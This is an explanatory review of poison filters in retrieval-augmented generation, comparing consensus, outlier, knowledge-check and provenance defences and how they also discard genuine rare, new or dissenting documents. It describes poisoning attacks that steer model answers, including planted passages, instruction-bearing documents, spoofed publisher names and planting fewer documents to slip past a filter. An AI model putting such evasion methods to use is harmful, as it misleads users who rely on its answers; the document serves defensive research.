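# Poison filters in retrieval systems and the loss of rare, new and dissenting documents

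## How retrieval systems screen for planted documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents or the web, and a language model then writes an answer from the results. AI search engines work this way, and so do many assistants that answer questions from a company's files or a body of regulations. Because the answer depends on the documents, someone who slips a document into the collection can sometimes choose the answer. Many systems therefore include a poison filter, which is any step that removes or discounts documents that look planted. Filters mostly look for documents that stand out from the rest, so they can also catch correct ones. These correct outliers include the first report of an event, a page on a subject few people write about, an amendment to an old rule, or a source that is right where most are wrong. Researchers disagree about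 how many correct outliers a system should give up for safety.

The disagreement matters more as people stop reading the sources themselves. Google alone handles 16 billion queries a day, according to *The Rise of AI Search* (2026), and search companies are moving from lists of links to a single written answer. A list lets the reader see that a claim comes from one fringe forum, but a written answer tends to hide that, as Guerra, Jobe and colleagues point out in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026).

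### From question to answer

*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard design of a retrieval system. The system starts with a collection of documents, which may include Wikipedia, other websites, or a hospital's patient records. An encoder, usually a small neural network, converts each document into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Long documents are usually split into passages of perhaps a hundred words, each with its own embedding. When a user asks a question, an encoder converts it in the same way, and a retriever scores each passage by how close its embedding is to the question's. The score of a passage d for a question q is sim(f(q), f(d)), where f is the encoder and sim is a measure of closeness, such as the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, treated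 as vectors. The k passages with the highest scores, often five or ten, form the retrieved set. The system puts the question and the retrieved set into one prompt, and the language model answers from these and from what it learned in training.

Suppose a user asks how many square feet a basketball court covers. The retriever returns five passages about court dimensions, and the model finds the figure 4,700 in them and gives it as the answer. This basic design never checks whether a passage is true. The retriever measures how similar a passage is to the question, and a passage that gives the figure as 5,000 is just as similar.

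### What a few planted passages can do

A poisoned document is one that someone plants so that the system will give an answer that they chose. This doesn't always take much skill. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* recounts how the BBC reporter Thomas Germain put a page titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini then described him as good at eating hot dogs. Almost nobody searches for that subject, so his page had very little competition.

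Competition from genuine documents helps less than one might hope. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They took 100 factual questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set that comes with a collection of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages, and picked a wrong answer for each. They then planted five passages per question in the collection, assuming an attacker who could neither read the collection nor query the language model. Systems built on Google's PaLM 2 and on GPT-4 each retrieved five passages per question and gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions.

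Only five of the 2.7 million passages were planted, but they made up about 96% of the retrieved set, the only part of the collection the model receives. Retrieving more passages dilutes the planted ones, but the attack weakens slowly. On HotpotQA, a test set whose questions require facts from several articles, Zou and colleagues retrieved 50 passages, so that only about a tenth were planted, and the system still gave the attacker's answer 41% of the time. One likely reason is that each planted passage states the wrong answer outright and can produce it without support from other passages, whereas a genuine passage may only touch on the subject.

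The attack still works fairly well. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, planted the same passages in the same collection and, with no filter running, got the wrong answer on 79% of questions from Natural Questions and 89% from HotpotQA. They attribute the drop from 97% to 79% on Natural Questions to a different encoder and different answering models. A single planted document can be enough. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, report success on 61% to 91% of questions with one planted document each, but their collections were tiny. The one for Natural Questions held between 115 and 127 genuine passages, and the lowest success rates came from the largest collection, which held 9,139.

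Numbers like these come from systems in which planted text can fill most of the retrieved set or has little competition. Results for search agents on the open web are harder to interpret. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, placed fabricated pages at the top of otherwise real search results and asked 13 language models for recommendations on health, finance, law and consumer technology. The models' rates of endorsing the planted product or service ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, so the choice of answering model makes a large difference even without a filter.

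### The four signals a filter can use

A filter cannot directly measure whether a passage is true, so it has to use a substitute. Most published filters use one or more of four substitutes.

Outlier filters rely on the oldest of these signals, unusual text or an unusual embedding. One common measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, as it would a passage of random characters. Another is distance in the space of embeddings. Mohanty and colleagues compute the average embedding of the whole collection and treat a document as more suspicious the further its embedding points away from that average. A recipe in a collection of sports articles would stand out. But planted text need not be unusual. A language model wrote the PoisonedRAG passages, and they read smoothly. Zou and colleagues found that a perplexity threshold low enough to catch most of them also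 caught a large share of the genuine passages. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) set their threshold high enough to spare nearly all genuine text, and it missed every planted passage.

A filter can instead look for disagreement among the documents. If four passages give the area of the basketball court as 4,700 square feet and one gives it as 5,000, a consensus filter drops the fifth passage. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes how one system, ReliabilityRAG, finds the pairs of passages that contradict each other and keeps the largest group without a contradiction. Another, RobustRAG, has the model answer from separate groups of passages and takes a vote. These methods all rely on the honest-majority assumption, that fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned. If three of the five passages were planted, the same rule would discard the accurate ones.

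Another screen is the knowledge check, in which a language model judges each passage against what it learned in training. A model that has learned that Elvis Presley recorded "Can't Help Falling in Love" can reject a passage that credits Frank Sinatra, even if every retrieved passage credits Sinatra. *DenialRAG* (2026) lists two systems that work partly in this way, TrustRAG and AstuteRAG. Unlike voting, a knowledge check can work even when most of the retrieved passages are planted, but it is of little use for events after the model's training ended.

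Finally, a filter can exclude documents of unknown origin, regardless of their content. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested such a provenance filter on building regulations. The system keeps a list of hashes, short digital fingerprints computed from each registered document, and excludes the text of any document whose fingerprint is not on the list. This was the most effective layer in the study, but it cannot tell a poisoned new document from a genuine new amendment, since neither is on the list. On the open web, nobody can fingerprint everything in advance, so a filter may have to rely on the publisher's name. In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), five fabricated news articles flipped a forecasting system's prediction on 74% of eligible questions. A list of approved publishers cut that to 14%, but the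 figure rose to 77% when the fabricated articles carried an approved publisher's name.

A few filters work in other ways. *InceptionRAG* describes one that removes any passage drawing an abnormal share of the answering model's attention, the internal weighting that controls how much each part of the prompt affects the output.

### Three ways to count the damage

Researchers score filters with three numbers. Attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Clean accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly when no attack is present. False positive rate is the share of genuine documents that the filter wrongly removes. Because it is measured over documents rather than questions, the false positive rate can change largely independently of the other two.

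Suppose a system retrieves ten passages for a question about a fire-safety rule. Two are planted, seven are genuine and state the old rule, and one is genuine and contains last month's amendment. The filter removes both planted passages, the amendment, and one of the passages stating the old rule.

- The false positive rate is 2 out of 8, or 25%.
- The attacker's answer does not appear, so the question counts as a success for the defence, and the attack success rate over a hundred such questions would be zero.
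- The user still gets the wrong answer, because the surviving passages all state the old rule. Clean accuracy would register this only if someone ran the same question with no planted passages, the filter dropped the amendment again, and the answer key contained the new rule.

If the filter had instead dropped two copies of the old rule, the false positive rate would still have been 25%, but the user would have lost nothing. The rate is an average over all genuine documents, so it does not show which ones the filter dropped.

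Kumar and Sahaym reviewed 21 published tests of poison filters and found that 12 gave no false positive rate at the setting the filter would actually use. Attack success rates can also be too high, because simple text matching counts an answer as a successful attack even when it mentions the planted claim in order to question it. Dahal and Xiong (2026) showed this in *Prevented is Not Protected* by scoring the same answers twice. With one planted passage per question and no filter, 60 of 100 answers to HotpotQA questions contained the attacker's answer, but a language model acting as judge found that only 35 endorsed it. Some of the others questioned the planted claim. Dahal and Xiong recommend running every question four times, with and without planted passages and with and without the defence, so that harm done by the defence can be compared with harm done by the attacker.

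Defences against planted documents can also reject genuine ones, and this harm is easy to detect in tests. Part of the defence that Mohanty and colleagues built queries three language models and, if their answers differ, discards the least trusted documents and tries again. With nothing planted, it discarded a genuine document on 11 of 100 questions because the three models had phrased the same fact differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most robust model in the tests by Chen and colleagues, showed a similar pattern without a separate filter. It endorsed none of the planted products, but in a side test on software add-ons it also rejected OpenClaw, a genuine framework for running AI agents, in 8 of 10 cases where every search result was clean.

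### Rare, new and dissenting documents

Filters do not remove genuine documents at random, and three kinds are at particular risk.

A document is rare when few others cover its subject or resemble it in style. The clustering stage of TrustRAG groups passages by their embeddings and removes suspicious groups. Kumar and Sahaym ran it with the same settings on several collections, and it removed 1.4% of the genuine passages in a medical collection and 66.5% of those in a collection of financial reports. Specialist content cannot fully explain the difference, because medical abstracts are specialist too. The settings seem to have suited the medical text but not the financial reports, and an operator who had tested only on medical text would not have seen the heavier losses.

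Attackers also have the easiest time on rare subjects, so it is hard to advise operators simply to relax their filters there. Guerra and colleagues published one page of their own on each of 56 subjects with little or no reliable coverage, then asked three chatbots about those subjects. Their page appeared in 31% of the answers. A genuine specialist page on such a subject, like a planted one, has hardly any other pages to confirm it.

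New documents have the most trouble with knowledge checks. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy showed news articles from 2025 to Google's Gemini 3 while testing it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data stopped in 2024 and that it had no internet access at the time. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, the model rejected the articles as fabricated and accepted the date only after it could search the web. This is one anecdote, but the model rejected genuine documents because they contradicted its training, and a knowledge check can make the same error.

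A better-known case is weaker evidence. Hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the magazine *Wired* got an answer from ChatGPT denying that it had happened, and one from Perplexity, an AI search engine, suggesting that reports of it came from misinformation. Two days after the raid, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly, according to the center's article in CJR, *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). The Tow Center attributes the errors to these systems not always running a search when they should, which would mean that no filter discarded the news. The episode does show that a model working from memory alone can deny a surprising event, and a knowledge check relies on the same memory. In tests on news reported in *One Fabrication Is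 Enough* (2026), one such check removed 99.7% of fabricated articles and 47% of genuine recent ones.

There are still good reasons to be wary of new documents. Guerra and colleagues recall that false claims about who was behind the 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, went online before any official account. Attackers can also present planted text as a correction of outdated information, so that it takes the same form as a genuine correction.

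Consensus filters endanger dissenting documents, which are correct but contradict most of the others on the same question. *The Corroboration Illusion* mentions questions on which the forecasting system went badly wrong with no fabricated articles present, because genuine coverage pointed to the wrong answer. One involved a reported apology letter from the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, to Donald Trump. An article that cast doubt on the prevailing coverage would have been the most useful document in such a retrieved set, and a consensus filter would probably have removed it. Age does not solve this problem, since a dissenting document may be well written and on file for years and still be outnumbered.

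Four positions on how to handle these losses recur in the debate. Defenders of majority rule argue that an attacker can usually plant only a few documents, so following the claims most documents share protects a system well, and the losses are acceptable. Critics of content filtering answer that a correct outlier and a competent forgery cannot be told apart by their text, so a filter strict enough to stop forgeries will also remove correct outliers. Advocates of provenance would judge a document by who published it and how it entered the collection rather than by its content. Others would keep disputed documents in the retrieved set and tell the reader that the sources conflict.

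## The case for trusting the majority of documents

Designers of consensus filters argue mainly that genuine pages will outnumber planted ones. To mislead a system that searches the web, an attacker has to get pages into the top results, and search companies have spent more than two decades making that difficult. Genuine pages are plentiful on most questions and tend to repeat one another. If seven pages give one answer and an eighth gives another, the eighth is probably wrong. Even if it is genuine, the other seven will usually cover what the user asked. On this view, stopping most attacks is worth losing an occasional correct outlier.

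Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, defend the premise about attackers. They treat the search engine as trustworthy and think it unlikely that anyone could take over all the top-ranked sites, so most of their tests plant one passage among ten. They add that no method working from the passages alone could cope with many more, because if planted passages outnumber the genuine ones that address the question, even a person could not answer reliably without already knowing the answer. So any filter that reads only the retrieved text needs something like the honest-majority assumption. Their own condition is stricter than a simple majority of genuine passages, because it counts only the genuine passages that address the question.

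The assumption is more plausible in some settings than in others. In the experiment by Zou and colleagues, nearly every retrieved passage was planted, so a majority rule would have chosen the attacker's answer. In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the consensus filter ReliabilityRAG under similar conditions on Natural Questions. Planted documents made up 94.8% of what the unprotected retriever returned, and the filter lowered the attack success rate only from 95% to 85%.

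One planted page among ten is a more realistic threat on the open web, and a language model without a filter handles it poorly. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) put one false document last among ten search results for questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The accuracy of Llama3.2-3B, a small open model, fell from 58.4% to 42.8%. When the planted document instead contained an instruction to give the wrong answer, accuracy fell to 9.6%. With their filter, the model scored 60.4% against the false document and 59.0% against the instruction. A language model evidently doesn't take a majority vote among its sources by default, so a filter that does can add a lot of protection.

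### Counting separate answers

Xiang and colleagues' RobustRAG separates planted text from most of the genuine text. It divides the k retrieved passages into groups of w consecutive passages, making k/w groups, rounded up. The language model answers the question once for each group, using only that group's passages. A planted passage can spoil its own group's answer, but it can't affect the other answers.

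The system then has to combine the answers, which is hard because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Suppose the system splits six passages about the world's highest mountain into three groups of two, and one passage says that the highest mountain is Mount Fuji. The model answers Everest from two groups and Fuji from the third. If a keyword must appear in at least two answers, the system keeps only "Everest". The model then writes the final answer from the question and the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

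Another version combines predictions while the model is writing. At each step the model predicts the next word separately for each group of documents, and the system adds up the probabilities for each possible word. Each probability lies between 0 and 1, so one corrupted group can change a word's total by at most 1.

These limits allow Xiang and colleagues to prove that the answers to some questions will stay correct whatever an attacker writes in a given number of planted passages. Such a proof is more useful than a good score against known attacks, since new attacks have broken many defences that did well in tests. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly with nothing planted, and the proof covered 38%. The system without a filter scored 69% and had no proof for any question. Against actual attacks, RobustRAG cut the attackers' success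 rates from over 90% to about 10%.

The counting rule treats a correct outlier the same way as a planted passage. If only one group contains last month's amendment, the amendment's keywords get one vote and are discarded. Isolation can also lower accuracy when no document dissents. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao et al., 2026) tested RobustRAG with three small open models on HotpotQA. With nothing planted, accuracy fell from 73% to 57%, from 76% to 55% and from 71% to 55%. Many groups probably contained only one of the several facts needed to answer a HotpotQA question.

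### Finding the largest group without a contradiction

ReliabilityRAG also starts with separate answers, but it uses them only to choose which documents to keep. The model then writes the final answer from the full text of those documents. For a typical set of ten search results, the method works as follows.

1. The language model answers the question from each document alone. If it replies "I don't know", the system sets that document aside as irrelevant.
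2. A second model compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other. Above 0.5, the system counts the pair as contradictory.
3. The system draws a graph with a point for each document and a line between each contradictory pair.
4. It looks for the largest set of points with no line between any two of them, which mathematicians call a maximum independent set. Ten documents have only 1,024 possible subsets, so a computer can check them all in milliseconds.
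5. If several sets tie for largest, the system prefers the one with the higher-ranked documents.

In an example from Shen and colleagues, documents 1, 2 and 3 form one consistent set, and documents 1, 2 and 5 form another of the same size. The system keeps 1, 2 and 3 because the search engine ranked document 3 above document 5.

Shen and colleagues prove a guarantee for a contradiction detector that makes no errors. Let k be the number of retrieved documents and k′ the number of planted ones. If k′ < k/2, the maximum independent set is exactly the set of genuine documents, so the filter removes every planted document and keeps every genuine one.

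"No errors" here means that the detector draws a line between every planted document and every genuine one, and never between two genuine ones. The k − k′ genuine documents therefore form an independent set. Any independent set that contains a planted document can't contain a genuine one, so it has at most k′ members. Since k′ is less than half of k, any such set is smaller than the genuine set.

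Suppose a user asks how wide a fire exit must be, and the system retrieves ten documents. Seven genuine ones give the width as 80 centimetres, and three planted ones give it as 60.

- The detector draws 7 × 3 = 21 lines, one for each pair of a genuine and a planted document.
- The largest consistent set with a planted document in it has three members.
- The seven genuine documents have no lines between them, so they form a set of seven, and the filter keeps exactly those.

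With four planted documents, the genuine ones would still win by six to four. If the split were five to five, the guarantee would no longer apply, and the outcome would depend on the search ranking.

### Where a truthful dissenter falls

In a variation of this example, the regulator raised the minimum to 90 centimetres last month, and one of the seven genuine documents is the amendment. It contradicts the six documents that state the old rule and the three planted ones, so it has nine lines. The largest consistent set is now the six outdated documents. The filter removes the three planted documents and the amendment, and the user gets the old width, as they would even if no documents had been planted.

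This is consistent with the theorem, whose proof assumes that genuine documents never contradict one another. Under that assumption, a detector that correctly flags the conflict between the amendment and the old rule has made an error, because both documents are genuine. Shen and colleagues describe the result as perfect robustness and perfect utility, but it guarantees utility only when all the genuine documents agree.

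The system compares the sizes of the sets first and uses search rank only to break ties, so it chooses six old documents over the amendment even if the search engine lists the amendment first.

Disagreement among genuine documents can also let the attacker win. Suppose the seven genuine documents give four different figures, three supported by two documents each and the fourth by one. Three planted documents that agree with one another are then the largest consistent set. Even when most documents are genuine, this filter needs the genuine documents supporting a single answer to outnumber the planted ones.

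Shen and colleagues prove another theorem for detectors that make mistakes. It allows up to a fifth of the documents to be planted, and the chance of keeping any planted document shrinks exponentially as the retrieved set grows. Its condition on genuine documents is strict. With twenty documents, four of them planted, one reasonable choice of the theorem's constants requires the detector to flag fewer than 1.6% of the pairs of genuine documents. If one of the sixteen genuine documents contradicts the other fifteen, those contradictions alone make up 12.5% of the pairs. The filter would still remove the planted documents, since the fifteen that agree outnumber the four planted. But the theorem's guarantee is only that no planted document gets through, so a filter that also removed the dissenter would still satisfy it.

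In simulations with ten documents and a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of genuine pairs, planted documents almost never got through the filter until there were about three of them. With twenty documents, the limit was about seven. The filter therefore seems to work despite a fair number of detector errors, as long as the errors are random. A dissenting document is harder to handle because all its contradictions count against that one document.

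The system has another version for larger retrieved sets, in which rank matters more. It draws twenty random pairs from fifty documents, favoring higher-ranked documents, gets an answer from each pair, and looks for the largest consistent set among the twenty answers. Shen and colleagues tested this on RealtimeQA with one planted document. The document reached the final selection on 61.4% of questions when it ranked first and 0.8% when it ranked fiftieth. A correct outlier would presumably fare about the same, so a dissenting page has a reasonable chance at the top of the results and almost none near the bottom. The extra trust in high ranks also helps the attacker. Xiang and colleagues don't use rank, partly because they consider it too easy to manipulate.

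Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method presumes a coherent majority without contradictions, which may not exist for ambiguous questions or those with several valid points of view. In such cases, they write, the filter would still favour the view that the highest-ranked documents support. They suggest that a later version could detect competing groups of documents and summarise each one, or ask the user to clarify the question.

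### Measuring distance from a consensus

Contradiction detectors depend on wording, which an attacker can choose so as not to set them off. RAGSentinel, the filter by Quan and colleagues, therefore compares documents by their effect on a separate encoder, which the operator picks and the attacker can't query. Running the encoder on the question alone gives its internal state as a list of numbers, h₀. Running it on the question together with document i then gives hᵢ. The difference hᵢ − h₀ represents how the document shifts the encoder's state just before it would answer. Quan and colleagues found that genuine documents tend to shift the state in similar directions, while documents that assert a false answer shift it in other directions.

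Before comparing these shifts, the system keeps only the dimensions that respond strongly to at least one document, shortens unusually long shifts so that no single document dominates, and subtracts the average shift, since all the documents share the topic of the question. The result is zᵢ.

It then computes the geometric median c, the point with the smallest total distance to all the zᵢ. One extreme document can drag an average as far as it likes, but it can move the geometric median only a limited distance while most documents stay close together. Each document gets the score

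dᵢ = (1 − λ) × (distance from c) + λ × (average distance from its nearest neighbours),

where both distances depend on the angle between vectors. For ten documents the system uses the four nearest neighbours. The weight λ shifts towards whichever distance separates the documents better.

Finally, the system decides how far is too far. It finds the radius R that covers the closest half of the documents and enlarges it to

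R × (1 + 1/(1 + σ)),

where σ measures how spread out the scores are relative to their median. The cut-off lies between R and 2R. It is more generous when the scores are close together and tighter when they are scattered. The system drops everything beyond it.

One of the paper's worked cases asks at what age people can take money from an IRA, an American retirement account. Two of the ten documents are planted and say 45. Five genuine pages on withdrawal ages scored between 0.28 and 0.69, and the cut-off came out at about 1.1. The planted pages scored 1.84 and 2.44, so the filter removed them and the model correctly answered 59½. The filter also removed two genuine lists of frequently asked questions, which scored 1.92 and 1.95 and so lay further from the consensus than one of the planted pages. (Some of these scores are above 2, the most that the published formula allows, so the paper probably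 rescaled them.)

The user lost nothing in this case, because the lists contained questions and no answers. But a document with a high score isn't necessarily false. A document that doesn't help the user can also get a low score. In another case, about which network broadcast an episode of an American sitcom, the document closest to the consensus was an educational video about teenage love, which scored better than the page that named the network.

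RAGSentinel also has a theorem whose conditions exclude dissenting documents in much the same way. It requires that fewer than half of the documents be planted, and that every planted document lie further from every genuine one than any two genuine documents lie from each other. The second condition covers all pairs of genuine documents, so a single correct outlier can break it. Quan and colleagues present it as a description of when the filter should work, and they don't assume that every false document meets it.

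The filter stops attacks well within those limits. When one of ten documents was planted, it cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions from 40% to 4% for Mistral-7B and from 38% to 3% for Llama-3.1-8B. It weakened as the share of planted documents approached half. With five of ten planted, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell to 31%.

### The cost when nothing is planted

If the defenders are right that filters do little harm, a filter should barely affect clean accuracy, the percentage of questions a system answers correctly when no poisoned documents have been planted. Shen and colleagues measured this for their own filter and for RobustRAG, with ten search results per question. The table shows the results for each system.

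| Test set | Filter | Mistral-7B | Llama3.2-3B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | None | 64 | 64 | 77 |
| RealtimeQA | RobustRAG | 56 | 65 | 71 |
| RealtimeQA | ReliabilityRAG | 70 | 70 | 76 |
| Natural Questions | None | 56.2 | 58.4 | 66.6 |
| Natural Questions | RobustRAG | 46.4 | 51.4 | 60.4 |
| Natural Questions | ReliabilityRAG | 60.0 | 60.2 | 66.0 |

ReliabilityRAG lowered scores by at most one percentage point and often improved the answers. The gains probably come from setting aside irrelevant documents, which can distract a small model. They are smaller or absent for GPT-4o-mini, the strongest of the three models tested. RealtimeQA contributed only 100 questions, so a six-point difference there is six questions. On a test that asked for short biographies, ReliabilityRAG stayed within a point of the unfiltered score for all three models, while RobustRAG lost 14 to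 20 points out of 100. These are the defenders' best results, but they come from standard test questions, which may seldom depend on a correct document that differs from the rest.

Jin and colleagues got a less favourable result when they ran ReliabilityRAG on Natural Questions with nothing planted. The share of needed documents that reached the model fell from 48.4% to 41.1%, so the system lost about 15% of the useful documents it would otherwise have found. Answer quality fell less, with average similarity to a reference answer dropping from 79.6 to 77.2 on a scale where 100 means identical. Jin and colleagues wrote their own version of the filter because no public code existed at the time, and their version may account for some of the loss.

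Quan and colleagues report that RAGSentinel, with one planted document present, had false positive rates of 3% to 6% on Natural Questions, 1% to 3% on HotpotQA and 2% to 6% on MS-MARCO, a set of real search queries. These rates count only the documents beyond the cut-off, but the system then passes on no more than the closest half of the retrieved set. If it retrieves ten genuine documents, at least five never reach the answering model, whatever the false positive rate.

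Quan and colleagues argue that RAGSentinel doesn't discard too many genuine documents, citing MS-MARCO with Mistral-7B, where clean accuracy was 0.82 with and without the filter. The other combinations they tested look worse. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers without and then with RAGSentinel, when no poisoned documents were planted.

| Test set | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
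|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 71 → 69 | 78 → 71 | 69 → 63 |
| HotpotQA | 73 → 68 | 76 → 61 | 71 → 69 |
| MS-MARCO | 82 → 82 | 86 → 72 | 77 → 74 |

Eight of the nine scores fell, one stayed at 82, and the average loss was six points. Each score is based on 100 questions, so differences of two or three points may be noise, but the drops of 14 and 15 points for Llama-3.1-8B are too large to be noise. An operator whose system faces frequent attacks might still accept these losses, because without a filter, one planted document lowered the same model's score by 26 points on MS-MARCO and 33 on HotpotQA.

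### Can the other documents make up for the loss?

The defenders' remaining argument is that genuine documents overlap, so the answer usually survives the removal of any one of them. This depends on how many of the retrieved documents contain the answer. Shen and colleagues found it word for word in an average of 26% of the retrieved documents for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA. Their count misses paraphrases, so the true shares are somewhat higher. Even so, seven genuine results for a Natural Questions query might include only two or three that state the answer, and three planted documents could match or outnumber them. The fire-exit example was therefore generous in assuming that all seven genuine documents agreed.

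To test attacks with several planted documents, Shen and colleagues replaced each search result that lacked the answer with a reworded copy of one that contained it. This let them isolate the effect of the planted documents. With four of ten documents planted, their filter kept about 52% accuracy on RealtimeQA, against about 26% for RobustRAG. But the case for trusting the majority depends on several documents repeating the correct answer. The copies added this repetition, and real search results often contain less of it.

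The most direct evidence for redundancy comes from Jin and colleagues, whose filter, CleanBase, screens a whole collection before anyone asks a question. It does almost the reverse of trusting the majority, treating groups of unusually similar documents as suspicious because attackers often plant several for the same question. CleanBase links each document to its ten nearest neighbours, keeps only the links whose similarity is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and removes any group of three or more documents that are all still linked to one another. An attacker can evade the filter by planting only two documents per question, but this also weakens the attack. On a collection of financial texts called FiQA, planting two documents per question instead of five cut one attack's success rate from 42% to 29% with no defence running.

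CleanBase wrongly removed about 1.8% of the genuine documents in Natural Questions (roughly 48,000) and 4.0% of those in HotpotQA (roughly 209,000). The answers hardly changed. Jin and colleagues averaged their results over six collections: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, FiQA, ArguAna (arguments), SciFact (scientific claims) and FEVER (fact-checking). The share of needed documents that the system retrieved fell from 53.9% to 53.6%, and the similarity of its answers to the reference answers rose from 74.7 to 75.1.

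Because ordinary test questions might not need the removed documents, Jin and colleagues ran a harder test. They collected genuine documents that at least one of three detectors had wrongly flagged, and had a language model write a question from each. With CleanBase running, the system retrieved the source document for 85.0% of these questions, down from 93.8% without it, while answer similarity fell only from 83.4 to 82.8. This is the best support for the redundancy argument, because the answers stayed almost the same even though many questions lost their source.

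The similarity score may miss some of the damage, though. PromptGuard, another detector in the same test, removed so much that the system found the source document for only 10.3% of the questions, yet answer similarity fell only to 73.8. Other documents may have contained most of the same facts. But the score compares embeddings, and "the exit must be 80 centimetres wide" and "the exit must be 90 centimetres wide" have similar embeddings, so a system could lose the right figure and still score well.

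CleanBase flags documents that closely resemble at least two others, so it will mostly keep a correct outlier, which usually has no such neighbours. The filters that look for a majority, RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG and RAGSentinel, are most likely to discard documents that differ from the rest, and the content of those documents is the least likely to appear in the ones that remain.

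## The case that a correct outlier looks the same as a planted document

Critics of content filtering think that no improvement to consensus filters will save documents that differ from the rest. A filter that reads only text has to tell true corrections from false ones, but a competent forger can write the same sentences as an honest author. The argument applies whether the filter uses votes, contradiction graphs or distances between embeddings.

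### Two worlds, the same five documents

In another version of the fire-exit example, the system retrieves five documents. Four give the minimum width as 80 centimetres. The fifth gives it as 90 and explains that the regulator raised it last month.

The regulator may have changed nothing, and a company that sells wide doors may have planted the fifth document. Or the regulator may have raised the minimum, in which case the other four documents are out of date. All five texts are identical in both cases, so a filter that reads only the texts must treat the fifth document the same way. Removing it protects the user in the first case but leaves them with an outdated minimum in the second.

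Removing such documents at random doesn't help. If a filter removes each one with probability r, it keeps a planted document with probability 1 − r and discards a true correction with probability r. These error rates always add up to 1, so a filter that catches 90% of these forgeries also discards 90% of the matching corrections.

In practice, forgeries and corrections seldom match word for word, and the argument weakens as they diverge. Suppose 30% of planted documents contain a flaw that no true correction has, and the other 70% look exactly like true corrections. A filter can catch the flawed 30% without removing any true corrections. To catch 90% of planted documents, it must also remove six in seven of those that look like true corrections, which means losing the same share of the true corrections, about 86%.

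Some filter designers concede this about their own methods. Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, built defences against documents that attackers alter so that the retriever returns them for unrelated questions. RAGMask hides a few words of a document at a time and checks whether the document's similarity to the question drops sharply, which suggests that someone added those words to attract the retriever. Against one attack on Natural Questions, it cut the share of questions for which the retriever returned a planted document from 87% to 7%. But a page stating that Mount Everest is in Spain needs no added words, because it is already about where Mount Everest is. Pathmanathan and colleagues write that there is "no way to defend" against such a page at the retrieval stage, and they leave the problem to the model that writes the answer. That model probably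 learned where Everest is during training, but it could not have learned last month's fire-exit rule.

A correct outlier and a planted document also call for opposite responses. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 458 queries through Google Search and had experts label whether and why the results disagreed. The researchers want a system to follow the most recent information when some sources are outdated, and to disregard a source that is false. A system that finds four documents against one therefore has to determine why they disagree before it can respond well, and it can't do that from the count alone.

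### When removing the fifth document is worth it

If the text can't show whether a lone dissenting document is genuine or planted, a filter may still be right to drop it. The decision depends on how often such documents are planted and how much harm each mistake does. Let p be the chance that such a document is planted, L_g the loss from dropping a genuine one, and L_p the loss from admitting a planted one.

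- Removing the document does harm only if it is genuine, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × L_g.
- Keeping it does harm only if it is planted, so the expected loss is p × L_p.

Removal is the better choice when p × L_p is larger than (1 − p) × L_g, which rearranges to

p > L_g / (L_g + L_p).

Rules of this kind are standard when one error is worse than the other, the subject of *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Medicine's version is Pauker and Kassirer's classic threshold model, explained in *The threshold model revisited*, which finds the probability of disease at which treating a patient and not treating are equally good. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives that probability as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm), which is the same formula if removal is the treatment, L_p the benefit and L_g the harm. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points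 out that doctors may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but want to be nearly certain of a cancer before starting chemotherapy.

If admitting a planted document is nine times as bad as dropping a genuine one, the filter should remove a document only when the probability that it is planted exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Suppose each genuine document dropped counts as a loss of 1 and each planted one admitted as a loss of 9. If 20 of 100 lone dissenting documents are planted, removing all 100 gives a loss of 80 and keeping them gives a loss of 180. If only 5 are planted, removing them all gives a loss of 95 and keeping them gives a loss of 45, so the filter should keep all 100, including the 5 planted ones.

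The threshold moves a long way with the subject. The losses in this table are invented, and only their ratio matters.

| Lone dissenting document | L_g | L_p | Remove if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worked example | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Medical advice: a higher dose for a common drug | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Medical advice: a warning that a common drug is dangerous | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| News search: the first report that a bridge has closed | 2 | 3 | 40% |

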